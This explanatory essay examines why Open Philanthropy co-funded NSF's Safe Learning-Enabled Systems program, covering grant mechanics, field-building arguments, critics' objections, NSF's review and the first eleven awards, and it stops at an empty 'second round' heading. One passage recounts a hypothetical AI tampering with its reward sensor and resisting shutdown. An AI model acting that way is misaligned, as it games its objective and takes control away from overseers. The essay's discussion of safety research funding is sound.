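# Why Open Philanthropy co-funded the National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program

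## What was funded and what Open Philanthropy said about it

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was a US National Science Foundation (NSF) program that funded university research on the safety of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which systems learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A learning-enabled system is any system with machine-learning components, such as a self-driving car or a chatbot. NSF opened the program in February 2023 with two private partners, Open Philanthropy (a US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures (the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna). Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant toward the program's planned total of $20 million.

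Open Philanthropy's reasons for co-funding the program are not obvious, because NSF is a federal agency with a large AI budget of its own and Open Philanthropy regularly made grants directly to universities. Its published explanation of the grant is two sentences long, so any fuller account of its motive has to draw on other material. How far that material can be trusted depends partly on who the three organizations are and how the money moved between them.

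### The funders and the agency

Open Philanthropy researches causes, looks for projects within them and recommends grants. Most of the money comes from Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Tuna. The organization consists of several affiliated bodies, according to its *Governance* page, including a nonprofit that mainly does research and a limited liability company whose staff investigate and recommend most grants. Moskovitz and Tuna sit on the boards of both.

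Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, has no full-time staff and relies on research by Open Philanthropy and GiveWell, a charity evaluator. The NSF grant was a little under 1 percent of the $575 million in grants that Good Ventures funded on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in 2023. The couple may have had their own views about a partnership with the government, but Good Ventures had no program staff to develop a separate case for it, so the reasons to look for are Open Philanthropy's.

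NSF is the federal agency that funds basic research, mostly at universities. Michael Littman, an NSF division director, told a conference that the agency helps the field by providing grants and has no in-house researchers building AI systems, according to GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come*. The same article reports that NSF spent over $800 million on AI-related activities in fiscal year 2023. Open Philanthropy's $5 million is a very small addition to the agency's AI budget but a much larger part of this program.

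Joint funding of this kind was not routine. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Building Collaborations* (2026), NSF and private philanthropy have often worked separately, with NSF traditionally concentrating on fundamental research and philanthropies on societal impact and field-building (funding to increase the number and quality of people working on a subject). Congress tried to bring public and private funders closer in 2022 with the CHIPS and Science Act, which created a new NSF directorate partly for partnerships. NSF instead ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems from its long-standing computer science directorate.

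### How a recommendation becomes a payment

Open Philanthropy usually does not pay grants itself, so it says on its pages that it "recommended" them. It says the process begins with an investigation, in which a staff member, often the program officer for the subject, works with the possible recipient on activities, budget, likely difficulties and desired outcomes. This typically takes one to three months, but can take six to nine months or more for large or complicated projects.

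If the investigator finds the case strong, they seek conditional approval by sending internal decision makers a write-up explaining why the project deserves the money. Senior leadership discusses it and decides, often within a week or two. The grants team then collects the details it needs and formally recommends the grant to an outside funding partner. This is usually the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which holds a donor-advised fund, an account from which a charity makes grants on a donor's advice. Sometimes it is Good Ventures, a named partner in the NSF program. The funding partner does its own legal checks, decides whether to give final approval, and pays if it approves.

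The funding partner can legally refuse a grant that Open Philanthropy recommends, but it almost never does. Open Philanthropy had formally recommended more than 3,500 grants by the time it wrote this description. Over 99.5 percent of them went through, and recipients requested most of the cancellations. An explanation of a grant should therefore focus on Open Philanthropy's internal decision.

Open Philanthropy almost certainly has a fuller written case for the NSF grant, because its procedure calls for a write-up before leadership approves anything, but it has not published one. Approval alone would not show that the organization's leaders shared the investigator's reasons. Open Philanthropy's *Our Grantmaking So Far* says that at least 90 percent of a program officer's grantmaking had to consist of grants that senior staff could easily imagine supporting if they knew more. Up to 40 percent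 of the portfolio could be grants that senior staff found plausible in this way without being persuaded of them. A further 10 percent could be discretionary, with only basic checks against risks to the organization. If the same rules held in 2023, the NSF grant may have rested on a conviction that the whole leadership held, or on one officer's judgment that the leadership was willing to back. A grant of this size to a federal agency seems unlikely to have been discretionary, but no public document shows which category it fell into.

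### The grant

Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists the award at $5,000,000, dated April 2023, under potential risks from advanced AI. NSF had already published its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), on 27 February, with both funders' logos at the top. Open Philanthropy must therefore have agreed to take part, at least in principle, some time before April, and the April date probably marks one of the later formal steps.

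NSF planned to spend $20 million over fiscal years 2023 and 2024, with $10 million for about nine projects each year. Open Philanthropy would give its money to NSF, which would pass it on to the researchers. NSF ran the review and made the award decisions, while the two funders could only observe.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, both named in the solicitation, most likely made one $5 million contribution between them. Each lists $5 million in its grants database, but Good Ventures explains that grants it makes on Open Philanthropy's recommendation generally appear in both databases. If so, private money made up a quarter of the planned $20 million, and NSF would have had to find the remaining $15 million. NSF gave no such breakdown in the solicitation, and it made the whole sum subject to the availability of funds. It required researchers to acknowledge that their work was supported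 "in part" by money from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

On 31 October 2023, NSF (2023) announced the program's first awards to universities, which totaled $10.9 million across eleven projects, slightly more than it had planned for the year. A second round of proposals closed in January 2024. NSF has since archived the program.

### The published explanation

Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page that it had recommended $5,000,000 to NSF to support the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. NSF would pass the money on to foundational research projects seeking ways to "guarantee the safety of machine learning systems." Open Philanthropy listed the grant under its focus area of potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence, and the page contains no further information.

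The sentence about the focus area is standard wording that also appears on the page for a grant Open Philanthropy made five months earlier to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does technical research and field-building. A focus area is a cause that the funders have already judged to be important, neglected and tractable, and this one concerns the chance that very capable AI systems could do catastrophic harm. The funders' judgment applies to every grant in the category, so it explains why the NSF program was eligible for money but not why Open Philanthropy picked it over other safety work.

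The only remaining sentence specific to this grant gives its purpose, which was to fund foundational research aimed at guaranteeing safety. On its own, this suggests that Open Philanthropy wanted certain technical results and used NSF to pay for them. That may be correct, but it doesn't explain why Open Philanthropy went through a federal agency when it could have given $5 million directly to computer science departments and chosen the projects itself.

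Open Philanthropy's grant page does not mention several possible reasons for co-funding the program: NSF's name might lend legitimacy to safety research, the program might recruit academics to the subject, Open Philanthropy's small staff might have wanted to use NSF's capacity to review proposals, and its contribution might bring in federal money. Their omission is only weak evidence against them, because Open Philanthropy was plainly not trying to list all its reasons in two sentences, one of them formulaic.

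Open Philanthropy's staff do not appear to have published a fuller account of the grant elsewhere, and the material NSF published at the time does not provide one either. NSF wrote in the solicitation that the program "builds on the joint goals" of the three partners, but did not set out what the private partners wanted from it. Hunter (2023), in *Webinar on NSF Proposal Solicitation*, announced a 5 April information session for applicants by reprinting NSF's synopsis, which does not mention the funders' motives.

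NSF gave its own reasons for supporting the work. In the agency's announcement of the first awards, six months after the date of Open Philanthropy's grant, its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said that NSF's commitment "sends a clear message to the AI research community" that it considers safety paramount. This is close to an argument that NSF's support gives the field legitimacy, but Panchanathan was speaking for NSF, so his statement does not show that Open Philanthropy wanted the agency's endorsement of the field.

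NSF may also have had different reasons from Open Philanthropy's for funding the program. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an NSF workshop that Rajeev Alur organized at the University of Pennsylvania, traces the program to the need for safe operation in autonomous systems for control and robotics, whereas Open Philanthropy's focus area is defined by catastrophic risks. Most of the researchers the program funded came from control theory, cyber-physical systems (machinery under computer control) or formal methods (the use of mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified). But the workshop took place two years after the program opened, so its report may reflect who won the awards as much as what NSF had in mind in 2022.

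### Hendrycks's announcement

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, announced the program to other safety researchers in early 2023. He wrote that the call for proposals followed a year of negotiation. He thanked Open Philanthropy for funding part of the program and called its support "essential" to creating the opportunity.

If the year is right, the talks began in about early 2022, so the partnership cannot have started as a response to the wide public interest in AI safety that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A year is also longer than the six to nine months Open Philanthropy gives as a guide for complicated investigations (though it sets no upper limit), which suggests that someone thought the arrangement worth considerable trouble. But Hendrycks did not say who had been negotiating with whom, and some of the delay may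 have been internal to NSF.

"Essential" is harder to use as evidence. It could mean that without the private money NSF would not have opened a safety program at all, or that the program would have been smaller, later or different in scope. Hendrycks did not say which he meant, and the amount of safety research the grant added depends on the answer. He was also not a disinterested party, though this is no reason to think he was wrong. He was writing a message of thanks, and according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* page, his organization had received $5.16 million in general support in November 2022, about three months before the solicitation appeared.

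His part in the talks is uncertain. He knew how long they had lasted and regarded Open Philanthropy's role as decisive, which suggests that he was close to the talks or to people who were. But he did not say in the announcement that he took part, proposed the program or helped write its terms, and NSF's solicitation lists only its own program directors as contacts. Treating him as a spokesman for Open Philanthropy would be a mistake.

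### Three grades of evidence

The best evidence for why Open Philanthropy made this grant is its own description of it. That description firmly supports one claim, which is that the money was meant to produce foundational research on making machine learning safe, as part of Open Philanthropy's work on risks from advanced AI.

Open Philanthropy and its staff wrote much more about their AI safety funding in general, but this is weaker evidence of why the organization co-funded NSF's program. If a strategy paper argues for drawing professors into the field, then the organization had that aim, and the aim is more likely to have counted when it considered the program. But funders have many general aims at once, and a particular grant may serve only some of them.

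Inference from the program's terms is weaker still, whoever draws it. NSF ran the review, which would have spared Open Philanthropy's staff a lot of work. They may have wanted this, or they may have preferred to choose the projects themselves and given up control because NSF would accept nothing else. The terms are the same in both cases. Hendrycks and Panchanathan spoke about the program directly, but neither was speaking for Open Philanthropy. Hendrycks is a useful witness to how the program came about, and Panchanathan to what NSF wanted from it.

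## Bringing academic researchers into AI safety and giving the work standing

Open Philanthropy's staff had argued at length for field-building since 2016. They wanted more people with strong technical training to work on AI safety, and they wanted other researchers to accept that work as a normal part of computer science. The link between these arguments and the NSF program is an inference.

### Why Open Philanthropy wanted academics

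In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky explained in 2016 why the organization he had co-founded would make AI risk a priority. Most of the groups then working on it had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and few of their people had much experience in mainstream AI research. Karnofsky wanted top AI researchers to take leading roles, but he thought their fields gave them little incentive, "culturally and institutionally," to do so.

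He had some evidence that they could be persuaded. Open Philanthropy had co-funded a 2015 call for proposals from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and strong academics had applied. His staff had also talked to 25 AI researchers and students, most of whom had given the risks little thought but seemed broadly supportive. The sample was probably skewed toward supportive people, because a few prominent researchers whom the staff expected to be skeptical declined to talk.

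Karnofsky also warned that if a funder pushed particular lines of research without the support of leading researchers, others might take all work on AI risk less seriously. On this view, professors would contribute labor and also protect the subject's reputation by lending their support. He added that a larger field could be worth having even if the first research proved useless, though he thought the field would grow best if people were doing plausibly useful work. A funder who believes this can accept a fair number of marginal projects if the researchers stay in the field.

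A year later, Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, gave a more practical version of the argument in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017). He said academic AI research already contained people with the skills for alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their operators intend, though he saw no such natural home for research on AI strategy. The obstacle to building a field was a problem of "chickens and eggs." It needs professors who can take on students, students who want to work on the problems, and workshops where they can meet, and each is hard to get without the others. Philanthropic money could help start all three.

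Such growth takes years, and Dewey thought there was more than a 10 percent chance of AI transforming the world by 2036. He argued that field-building was among the best options even if time was short, because doctoral students already had many of the necessary skills and could start at once. Open Philanthropy could also measure progress by counting the people in the field, whereas it couldn't run repeated experiments on the long-run future. However, Dewey preferred to build the field through close, personal dealings with each professor, so his talk supports the aim of the NSF grant better than its method.

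The plan had some historical support. Luke Muehlhauser (2017), also at Open Philanthropy, studied how earlier fields had grown, including bioethics and American geriatrics. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, funders had tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and calls for proposals, and these often worked.

### Legitimacy, and an earlier NSF call

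Open Philanthropy discussed the field's standing explicitly when it explained other grants. When it helped start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, Open Philanthropy (2016) hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning. In *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Founders Pledge, which advises donors, recommended the center partly because AI safety was controversial, which made academic legitimacy especially valuable.

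The closest precedent for the NSF grant is the Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, to which Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) said the call's likely benefits included prompting researchers in neighboring fields to consider safety work and increasing the subject's "perceived legitimacy." The staff did not know how large these benefits were, and thought Open Philanthropy's contribution had added little to them because the call would have gone ahead anyway.

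The same review contains the closest thing to a public statement of why Open Philanthropy might want safety in an NSF program. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who leads the center, had pressed for wording similar to the institute's in an NSF call for proposals on intelligent systems. Six years before the grant, Open Philanthropy already counted this as a possible indirect benefit for the growth of the field. It concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence than it had expected over calls from NSF and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. Its staff had also become more worried that applicants would describe work they already planned to do as safety research, and a larger call from a more prestigious funder could easily make that problem worse.

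In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, published in 2025, Open Philanthropy leaders Berger and Oehlsen recalled that it had been unclear in the early days which interventions would help. The organization had therefore concentrated on academic research, institutions that could study policy, and training for people entering the field. By 2025 they gave more prominence to testing AI models for dangerous abilities, to technical and policy safeguards, and to programs that prepare people for jobs in nonprofits, government and AI companies, with academic centers as one item among many. The NSF grant fits the earlier strategy more closely, although they did not date the change or discuss the grant.

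### What an NSF award offers a professor

Karnofsky's point about incentives applies to an assistant professor of computer science who is interested in AI safety and has a tenure review in four years. A private grant can pay for the research, but the tenure committee may know nothing about the foundation or how it chooses grantees. The committee will be familiar with NSF awards and know that the winners beat other academics in a national competition. This recognition is probably the most important thing NSF could offer that Open Philanthropy could not, though neither organization states in any document that it was a reason for the partnership.

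University administrators may value a federal dollar more than a private one because private foundations often cap indirect costs, the part of a grant that pays for buildings and administration. NSF set no special limit on these costs in this program.

The sums were large enough to support students. NSF offered smaller projects up to $800,000 over up to three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over up to four. A smaller project that received the full amount over three years would have about $267,000 a year. Many of the projects in the Future of Life Institute's call had averaged around $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy noted was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. If much of the best work would come from doctoral students, as Dewey believed, this was a considerable improvement.

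NSF also told grantees to budget for an annual meeting of the program's lead researchers, and it encouraged their students and postdoctoral fellows to attend. Dewey had asked for professors, students and a place to meet, and the program provided all three. But many NSF programs hold similar meetings, so the resemblance does not show that Open Philanthropy helped design the program.

A call for proposals also addresses Karnofsky's worry about support from researchers. NSF set the subject and the standard of evidence, but applicants chose their own methods and didn't have to adopt a research agenda written by a foundation. The drawback was that the resulting work might have little to do with the catastrophic risks Open Philanthropy cared about.

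The weak point in this argument is that NSF planned only two rounds of awards, while Karnofsky thought philanthropy was especially good at steady, long-term support. The awards could support a professor's project, but it would be rash to build a career on them unless NSF or another funder kept funding similar work.

### What NSF told researchers

NSF's stated aims overlapped with Open Philanthropy's. NSF said it wanted to create "a community of researchers" who would combine the design of safe learning-enabled systems with rigorous reasoning about whether they were safe. Alongside Panchanathan's "clear message" to AI researchers, NSF quoted him as saying that it funded AI research to improve safety as well as to find opportunities for innovation. A researcher could reasonably infer that safety proposals were welcome.

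Michael Littman, whose division is NSF's main home for AI, described the program to Federal News Network as a challenge to academics to build software that stays safe as it keeps adapting to new data. He said NSF had received "some really fantastic proposals." He also wanted academics to have the resources to pursue questions raised by the sudden public interest in AI. In a FedScoop Q&A, he said researchers were interested in understanding how generative AI systems work and making them more reliable, and that NSF was encouraging them.

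In 2016 Karnofsky saw fields that gave researchers little reason to think about safety, whereas Littman described researchers who already wanted to study reliability and needed money. If Littman was right, the program may have mostly paid people to do work that already interested them, and changed fewer minds than a field-builder would hope. NSF had such a community before the program opened. CPS-VO's *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop* (2022) was a meeting on safety and trust in AI-enabled systems, largely from the viewpoint of formal methods and theory.

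### Objections to seeking NSF money

In January 2022, some people close to the AI safety field argued on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, that NSF's involvement would do harm. This was more than a year before the program opened, and they were discussing a different NSF scheme, the Convergence Accelerator, which funds research on topics that NSF selects. Their arguments are still relevant because they concern what happens to a small field when a government agency starts funding it.

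The debate began when Evan Murphy (2022), in *Action*, asked readers to help persuade NSF to make AI safety one of the scheme's topics for 2023. He quoted Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a researcher funded by the same scheme, who said that a coordinated group of researchers had got NSF to choose disinformation as a topic for 2021, which led to $9 million in federal money. She expected a call on AI safety to make more researchers aware of the subject and perhaps lead them to shift their work toward it. Even a failed attempt might lead NSF's program managers to see the field as important.

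Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that NSF's involvement was likely to be bad for the world overall. He gave his reasons in what he called a very rough outline:

- AI safety already had so much money that even a substantial contribution from NSF would hardly change the total. The field was short of people.
- He had spoken to several people at effective altruist and AI alignment organizations who had taken government money. He thought all of them regretted it and had found that it distorted their research.
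- Agencies like NSF had derailed whole fields by changing what researchers had an incentive to do. His example was nanotechnology.
- NSF's entry would attract hostile people who would distract and perhaps disrupt the field.
- Prestigious research on the dangers of advanced AI might encourage a race to build it. Habryka was less settled on this point, but thought it plausible that publishing *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the subject, had been quite bad for the world.

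Murphy replied that the funding surplus might not last, since growing awareness of AI risk could bring in many new researchers. A commenter called Larks was unconvinced. Larks wrote that NSF spent about $8.5 billion a year but this scheme had only $12.5 million, and that existing donors could pay for far more good proposals than anyone was making. Larks agreed that NSF money could significantly raise the field's prestige, but worried that academics would get the money by relabeling their existing research, which would dilute the field.

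Murphy accepted that some money would be wasted but thought the chance of more good research was worth it. He suggested asking NSF for something narrow and concrete, such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Some people feared that talking to governments about AI would backfire, and he replied that research grants were unlikely to affect regulation directly. Nobody in the thread answered Habryka's points about nanotechnology or a race.

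Habryka's objection that money was abundant had weakened by the time of the grant. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had become large donors to AI safety, collapsed in November 2022, and by 2025 Berger and Oehlsen wrote that many promising efforts remained underfunded. The objection also misses the main purpose of field-building. If the field is short of people, a program that persuades established professors to work on safety addresses that shortage. Larks's warning about relabeling is a stronger objection, because the program's value depends on whether those professors take up the problems the field needs solved.

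Habryka's report of regretful grantees is relevant evidence, but he named none of them, so it is hard to know how typical they were. Open Philanthropy probably already knew about his nanotechnology example, because Muehlhauser's 2017 study included a section on that field's failures. The argument about a race applies to any attempt to make AI safety prestigious, including Open Philanthropy's own university grants. It probably mattered less in 2023 than in early 2022, because ChatGPT had already drawn much more attention to AI than a set of academic awards could.

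Open Philanthropy's staff also had some reservations about government involvement. Three days before NSF published its call, Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *How major governments can help with the most important century* that governments could be crucial in the long run but that it was probably best to proceed with caution. Paying for university research is one of the more cautious things a government can do about AI.

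### Whether the program changed careers or standing

The best test of the field-building argument would compare researchers who narrowly won an award with those who narrowly missed one. If the winners were still working on safety several years later, and had trained students who stayed in the field, the program would have added people to it. Signs of a gain in standing would include changes such as departments hiring for the subject or other agencies opening similar programs. Open Philanthropy should be able to do some of this analysis, because NSF arranged to share grantees' annual and final reports with both private partners. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any results.

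Three-year projects from the first round would end around late 2026, and four-year projects from the second could run into 2028. Most grantees have therefore not yet had to decide whether to continue safety research without the program's money.

The limited evidence concerns recognition and subject matter more than careers. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023), a paper on making algorithms dependable, listed the program among the federal efforts relevant to its field, alongside NSF's established program on cyber-physical systems. The GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, publicized its researchers' part in the program. Universities publicize NSF awards on many subjects, so this confirms that the awards carry prestige but doesn't show that AI safety has gained any.

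At the grantees' meeting in February 2025, 21 of the program's investigators gave short talks, according to the agenda in ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* (2025). A few talks were close to what Dewey had wanted from academics in 2017. Daniel Brown spoke on guarantees for systems that learn rewards, and Sandhya Saisubramanian on aligning an AI agent's norms with people's. Others dealt with self-driving cars in near-collisions and robots that help older people at home. The grantees were evidently still doing some kind of safety research, but they were still being paid to do it, and the meeting was a condition of their awards.

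The organizers did try to reach beyond the grantees, inviting researchers in machine learning theory and language processing. *Science of Safe AI*, the report of the meeting, cites a method Hendrycks helped develop for testing language models against attack, and a proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" co-written by Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another prominent AI researcher concerned about catastrophic risk. At least some ideas were passing between NSF's researchers and the people Open Philanthropy had long supported. The report also argues that safety research suits government-funded academics because companies struggle to profit from it. This is a sensible reason to study safety in universities, although the people giving it would benefit from more such funding.

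NSF's commitment became less certain in 2025. Littman told Baek (2025), in *Man + Machine*, that emergencies under the new Trump administration had pushed aside his priorities at the agency, and that a hiring freeze would keep NSF from replacing him when he left that July. He was speaking about his whole division, but professors who had turned to safety because NSF was paying for it had less reason to expect the funding to continue.

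## How the National Science Foundation chose the projects

NSF alone decided which researchers received Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy normally investigates its own grants, so it gave up a lot of control here, but its staff had already given some reasons for wanting outside experts to choose.

### The appeal of outside review

Open Philanthropy had accepted a similar arrangement once before, in the Future of Life Institute's 2015 call for proposals, where an expert panel chose the grantees. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that Open Philanthropy would not have joined if nontechnical staff had been choosing them. He thought AI researchers were the best judges of which technical problems were tractable and which of their colleagues had impressive accomplishments. NSF could easily find such judges because it routinely recruits expert reviewers.

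Outside review could also save staff time. In 2016, Karnofsky described Open Philanthropy as "short on capacity relative to funding." Years later, Peter Favaloro, who makes grants for technical AI safety there, wrote on the EA Forum that a shortage of grantmaking capacity had held back technical AI safety grantmaking too much over "the past year or two," partly because technical grantmakers were hard to hire. He was probably writing in the second half of 2024, because he expected to publish an open call for applications within a few months and Open Philanthropy opened one in February 2025.

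Favaloro did not mention NSF, and the period he described probably began after the negotiations with the agency. Open Philanthropy was probably short of staff in 2022 too, since there were similar complaints in 2016 and around 2024, but nobody there has said publicly that this was a reason for the partnership. Favaloro also said that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. A national competition might have found more.

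The partnership probably saved Open Philanthropy only a modest amount of time. Its $5 million would have funded about six grants of $800,000, the amount NSF allowed for a smaller project, and the partnership took a year to negotiate, by Hendrycks's account. If saving time had been the main aim, giving more to an academic center that Open Philanthropy already supported would have been easier.

Dewey had also given a reason to avoid this kind of arrangement. In 2017 he said Open Philanthropy was taking a "really personal, hands-on approach" to academic grants, because the problems it cared about were unusual and hard to communicate. Staff spent time with professors and their students to work out which projects would be most useful, and made some planning grants to make these conversations possible. NSF's rules prevented this by barring employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking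 part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support.

Karnofsky wanted experts to judge whether a project was sound and its leader capable, which a panel of computer scientists can do. Dewey worried about whether a project addressed the right problem, and a reviewer who has never thought about catastrophic risks from AI may be a poor judge of that. In NSF's program, Open Philanthropy had to rely on the wording of the call for proposals to keep the research relevant.

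OpenAI later made a similar choice when it committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organization. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI explained that the institute already had a grantmaking process under way and a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. The new money would pay for more of these proposals, and OpenAI said it would not influence the selection.

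This makes it more plausible that Open Philanthropy valued NSF's reviewers. However, OpenAI was adding money to an existing competition and could see that good proposals were waiting. Open Philanthropy agreed to help fund a program before it had received any proposals, so it could not have known how many good applicants there would be.

### From the call to the award

NSF set two deadlines for proposals, 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024. US universities and nonprofit research organizations could apply, but companies could not. A researcher could join only one proposal per deadline and hold a senior role in no more than two awards over the life of the program. NSF planned up to five smaller and four larger awards for each deadline. If it made all nine at their maximum sizes, they would cost the full $10 million it had budgeted for each year.

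The project description could run to 15 pages and had to contain four sections:

- The components section described the parts of the system and explained why they suited it.
- The rationale explained in plain language what safety meant for the whole system and why it was critical.
- The safety plan set out the assumptions about the environment under which the system would be safe, and the techniques for establishing how safe it was.
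- The validation section explained how the team would test those techniques through simulation, prototypes and work with real systems.

A team working on a delivery drone, for example, might define safety as never coming within two meters of a person. It might assume that the wind stays below a certain speed, calculate the chance of a violation, and then fly the drone to check the calculation. NSF would return a proposal without review if it lacked any of the four sections or sought a larger award without planning an experiment on a real system.

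Proposals that met the requirements went to an NSF program officer and usually to three to ten outside experts. Program officers chose these reviewers, though applicants could suggest people or name some they didn't want. The reviewers applied NSF's two standard criteria: intellectual merit (a project's potential to advance knowledge) and broader impacts (its potential to benefit society). They also assessed the four required sections. Catastrophic risk did not appear in any of the criteria, although a reviewer could have counted a reduction in it as a benefit to society.

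The program officer considered the reviews and recommended whether to fund each proposal. A division director then made the decision on scientific grounds. NSF's grants staff then checked the business and financial side, and only they could commit the agency's money. NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months, and it announced the first awards a little over five months after the deadline.

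As observers, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had access to the proposals, the panel summaries and the reviews with the reviewers' names removed. They could see which American academics wanted to work on safety, including those NSF rejected, and what other experts thought of their proposals. This was valuable to a funder that had trouble finding good projects. Open Philanthropy could have approached some of the rejected applicants itself, but it has not said whether it did.

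### What counted as safety research

The private funders had no say over individual awards, so they could influence the research mainly through the scope of the call. They presumably accepted its wording, but there is no public account of who drafted which clause, and NSF may have written all of it.

Some of NSF's wording comes close to Open Philanthropy's concerns. NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the behaviors that developers must prevent. Karnofsky had described a case of this in 2016, in which a system that learns by maximizing a reward signal might discover that it can tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and then try to avoid being shut down. NSF also invited work on monitoring deployed systems for strange behavior and on interpretability, saying that researchers might sometimes need to inspect a model's internal logic to find problems that testing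 from the outside would miss.

NSF mentioned unintended objectives in its introduction but left them out of its later list of safety examples. That list included robustness, reliability under uncertainty, resilience to rare but severe events, safe behavior in unfamiliar domains, and reliability when people make mistakes. NSF said the list was not complete, so a proposal on unintended objectives was still eligible.

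A proposal about chatbots would have been harder to write than one about drones. It is fairly easy to say precisely what a drone must not do, but much harder to specify what it would mean for a chatbot not to pursue the wrong goal. NSF accepted experimental evidence as well as mathematical proof, but applicants still had to define safety clearly enough to test it. Engineers who design control systems were used to writing such definitions, so they probably had an advantage in writing the required sections.

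NSF excluded proposals that applied existing machine-learning methods without considering safety, and proposals about learning-enabled systems that did not focus on safety. It also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, possibly because it had a separate program for computer security. The security exclusion ruled out much of the work on "jailbreaks," prompts that get a language model to ignore its safeguards, and on attackers who tamper with training data.

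The exclusion that mattered most to AI safety researchers was NSF's refusal to fund projects that increased safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of improving standard performance measures such as accuracy. Hendrycks wrote in his announcement that this explicitly excluded research with "high capabilities externalities," meaning research that makes AI systems much more powerful as a side effect. Many people in the field worry that such work could bring dangerous systems closer.

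One reader replied that the clause was narrower and excluded projects that made a system safer only by making it more competent on ordinary measures. On this reading, the clause still allowed projects that gave a model a better understanding of its own situation, or that produced insights into how models work that were more useful for building powerful systems than for making them safe.

NSF tested where a proposal's gain in safety came from, but it did not ask applicants what else their results might be used for. It also invited methods for "improving the performance" of systems by changing their internal logic. The test was still useful because it stopped applicants from arguing that a more accurate model is automatically a safer one. But if Open Philanthropy wanted to keep its money away from research that speeds up AI development, the test gave it only limited protection.

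### The first eleven awards

Larks warned about relabeling partly because of how NSF chooses projects. Larks argued that the agency's reviewers might have excellent credentials but little understanding of the problem, and that the slow application process would put off strong safety researchers who could get private money faster.

The subjects of the awards provide a partial test. NSF published a short summary of each first-round project, and the projects can be sorted by main subject, though some fit in more than one group.

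| Main subject | Awards | Universities and projects |
|---|---|---|
| Robots, vehicles, power grids and other autonomous or physical systems | 6 | Princeton (a supervisor for robots); Virginia Tech and Berkeley (power systems); Illinois and South Carolina (adapting to unexpected changes); Pennsylvania and Berkeley (learning in unknown environments); Virginia (stress tests for self-driving cars); Nebraska and Augusta (safety assessment) |
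| Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error | 2 | Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State; Pennsylvania |
| Generative models | 2 | Harvard; UCLA and Illinois |
| Detecting data unlike the training data | 1 | Wisconsin |

Eight of the eleven projects concern physical or autonomous systems or reinforcement learning, and two concern models that generate text or other content. Harvard's project is closest to Open Philanthropy's stated purpose. Its researchers planned to develop mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behavior, and its title refers to both near-term and long-term safety. One aim of the UCLA and Illinois team was to align AI systems with human values.

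Several other projects grew out of established lines of work. Taylor Tucker reports that Naira Hovakimyan, a professor of mechanical engineering, leads the Illinois project on autonomous systems, and that one of her partners is a former postdoc from her lab. The Nebraska and Augusta team is concerned with accidents such as collisions with cars, bicycles and pedestrians, according to Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*.

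*GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon 2023) describes one of the Pennsylvania projects. Nikolai Matni and George Pappas first train a system on the difficulties they can foresee. After deployment, the system tries to recognize conditions that its designers did not expect, and it balances staying safe against learning more about those conditions. The researchers then use the new data to improve the design. A four-legged robot that slips on oil, for instance, produces more useful data about safety than one walking on flat ground. The team planned to test its methods on such a robot in a search-and-rescue exercise.

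Matni said people were already doing versions of this "ad hoc all over the place," and that he wanted to turn it into a systematic method. Improving existing practice in this way is ordinary in engineering and could be valuable, but it is not closely related to the risks that led Open Philanthropy to fund AI safety.

Calling most of this work "relabeling" is still slightly unfair. Control engineers have long studied safety, usually by defining a set of safe states and showing that a system will stay inside it, so they did not need to invent a connection to safety to apply. Much of the work also matches what Open Philanthropy's staff had asked for. Karnofsky's 2016 list of useful technical problems included formal verification of deep learning and reinforcement learning systems, and detecting large changes in a system's inputs. Dewey's two priorities were reliability in unfamiliar situations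 and reward learning, in which a system works out what people want by interacting with them, though the first-round summaries contain little reward learning.

The more serious doubt is whether methods developed for robots will work on very capable general-purpose models. *Science of Safe AI*, the report of the grantees' 2025 workshop, acknowledges that formal verification has serious problems with large systems and that strong mathematical bounds on language models are hard to achieve in practice. If these problems persist, much of the program may make robots and vehicles safer but do little to reduce catastrophic risk.

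The reviewers may have chosen this mix of subjects because they preferred familiar work on robots and control, or because they received few good proposals on anything else. The list of winners is not enough to tell which. The proposals NSF rejected would help answer the question, and Open Philanthropy had access to them, but neither organization has published them.

### The second round

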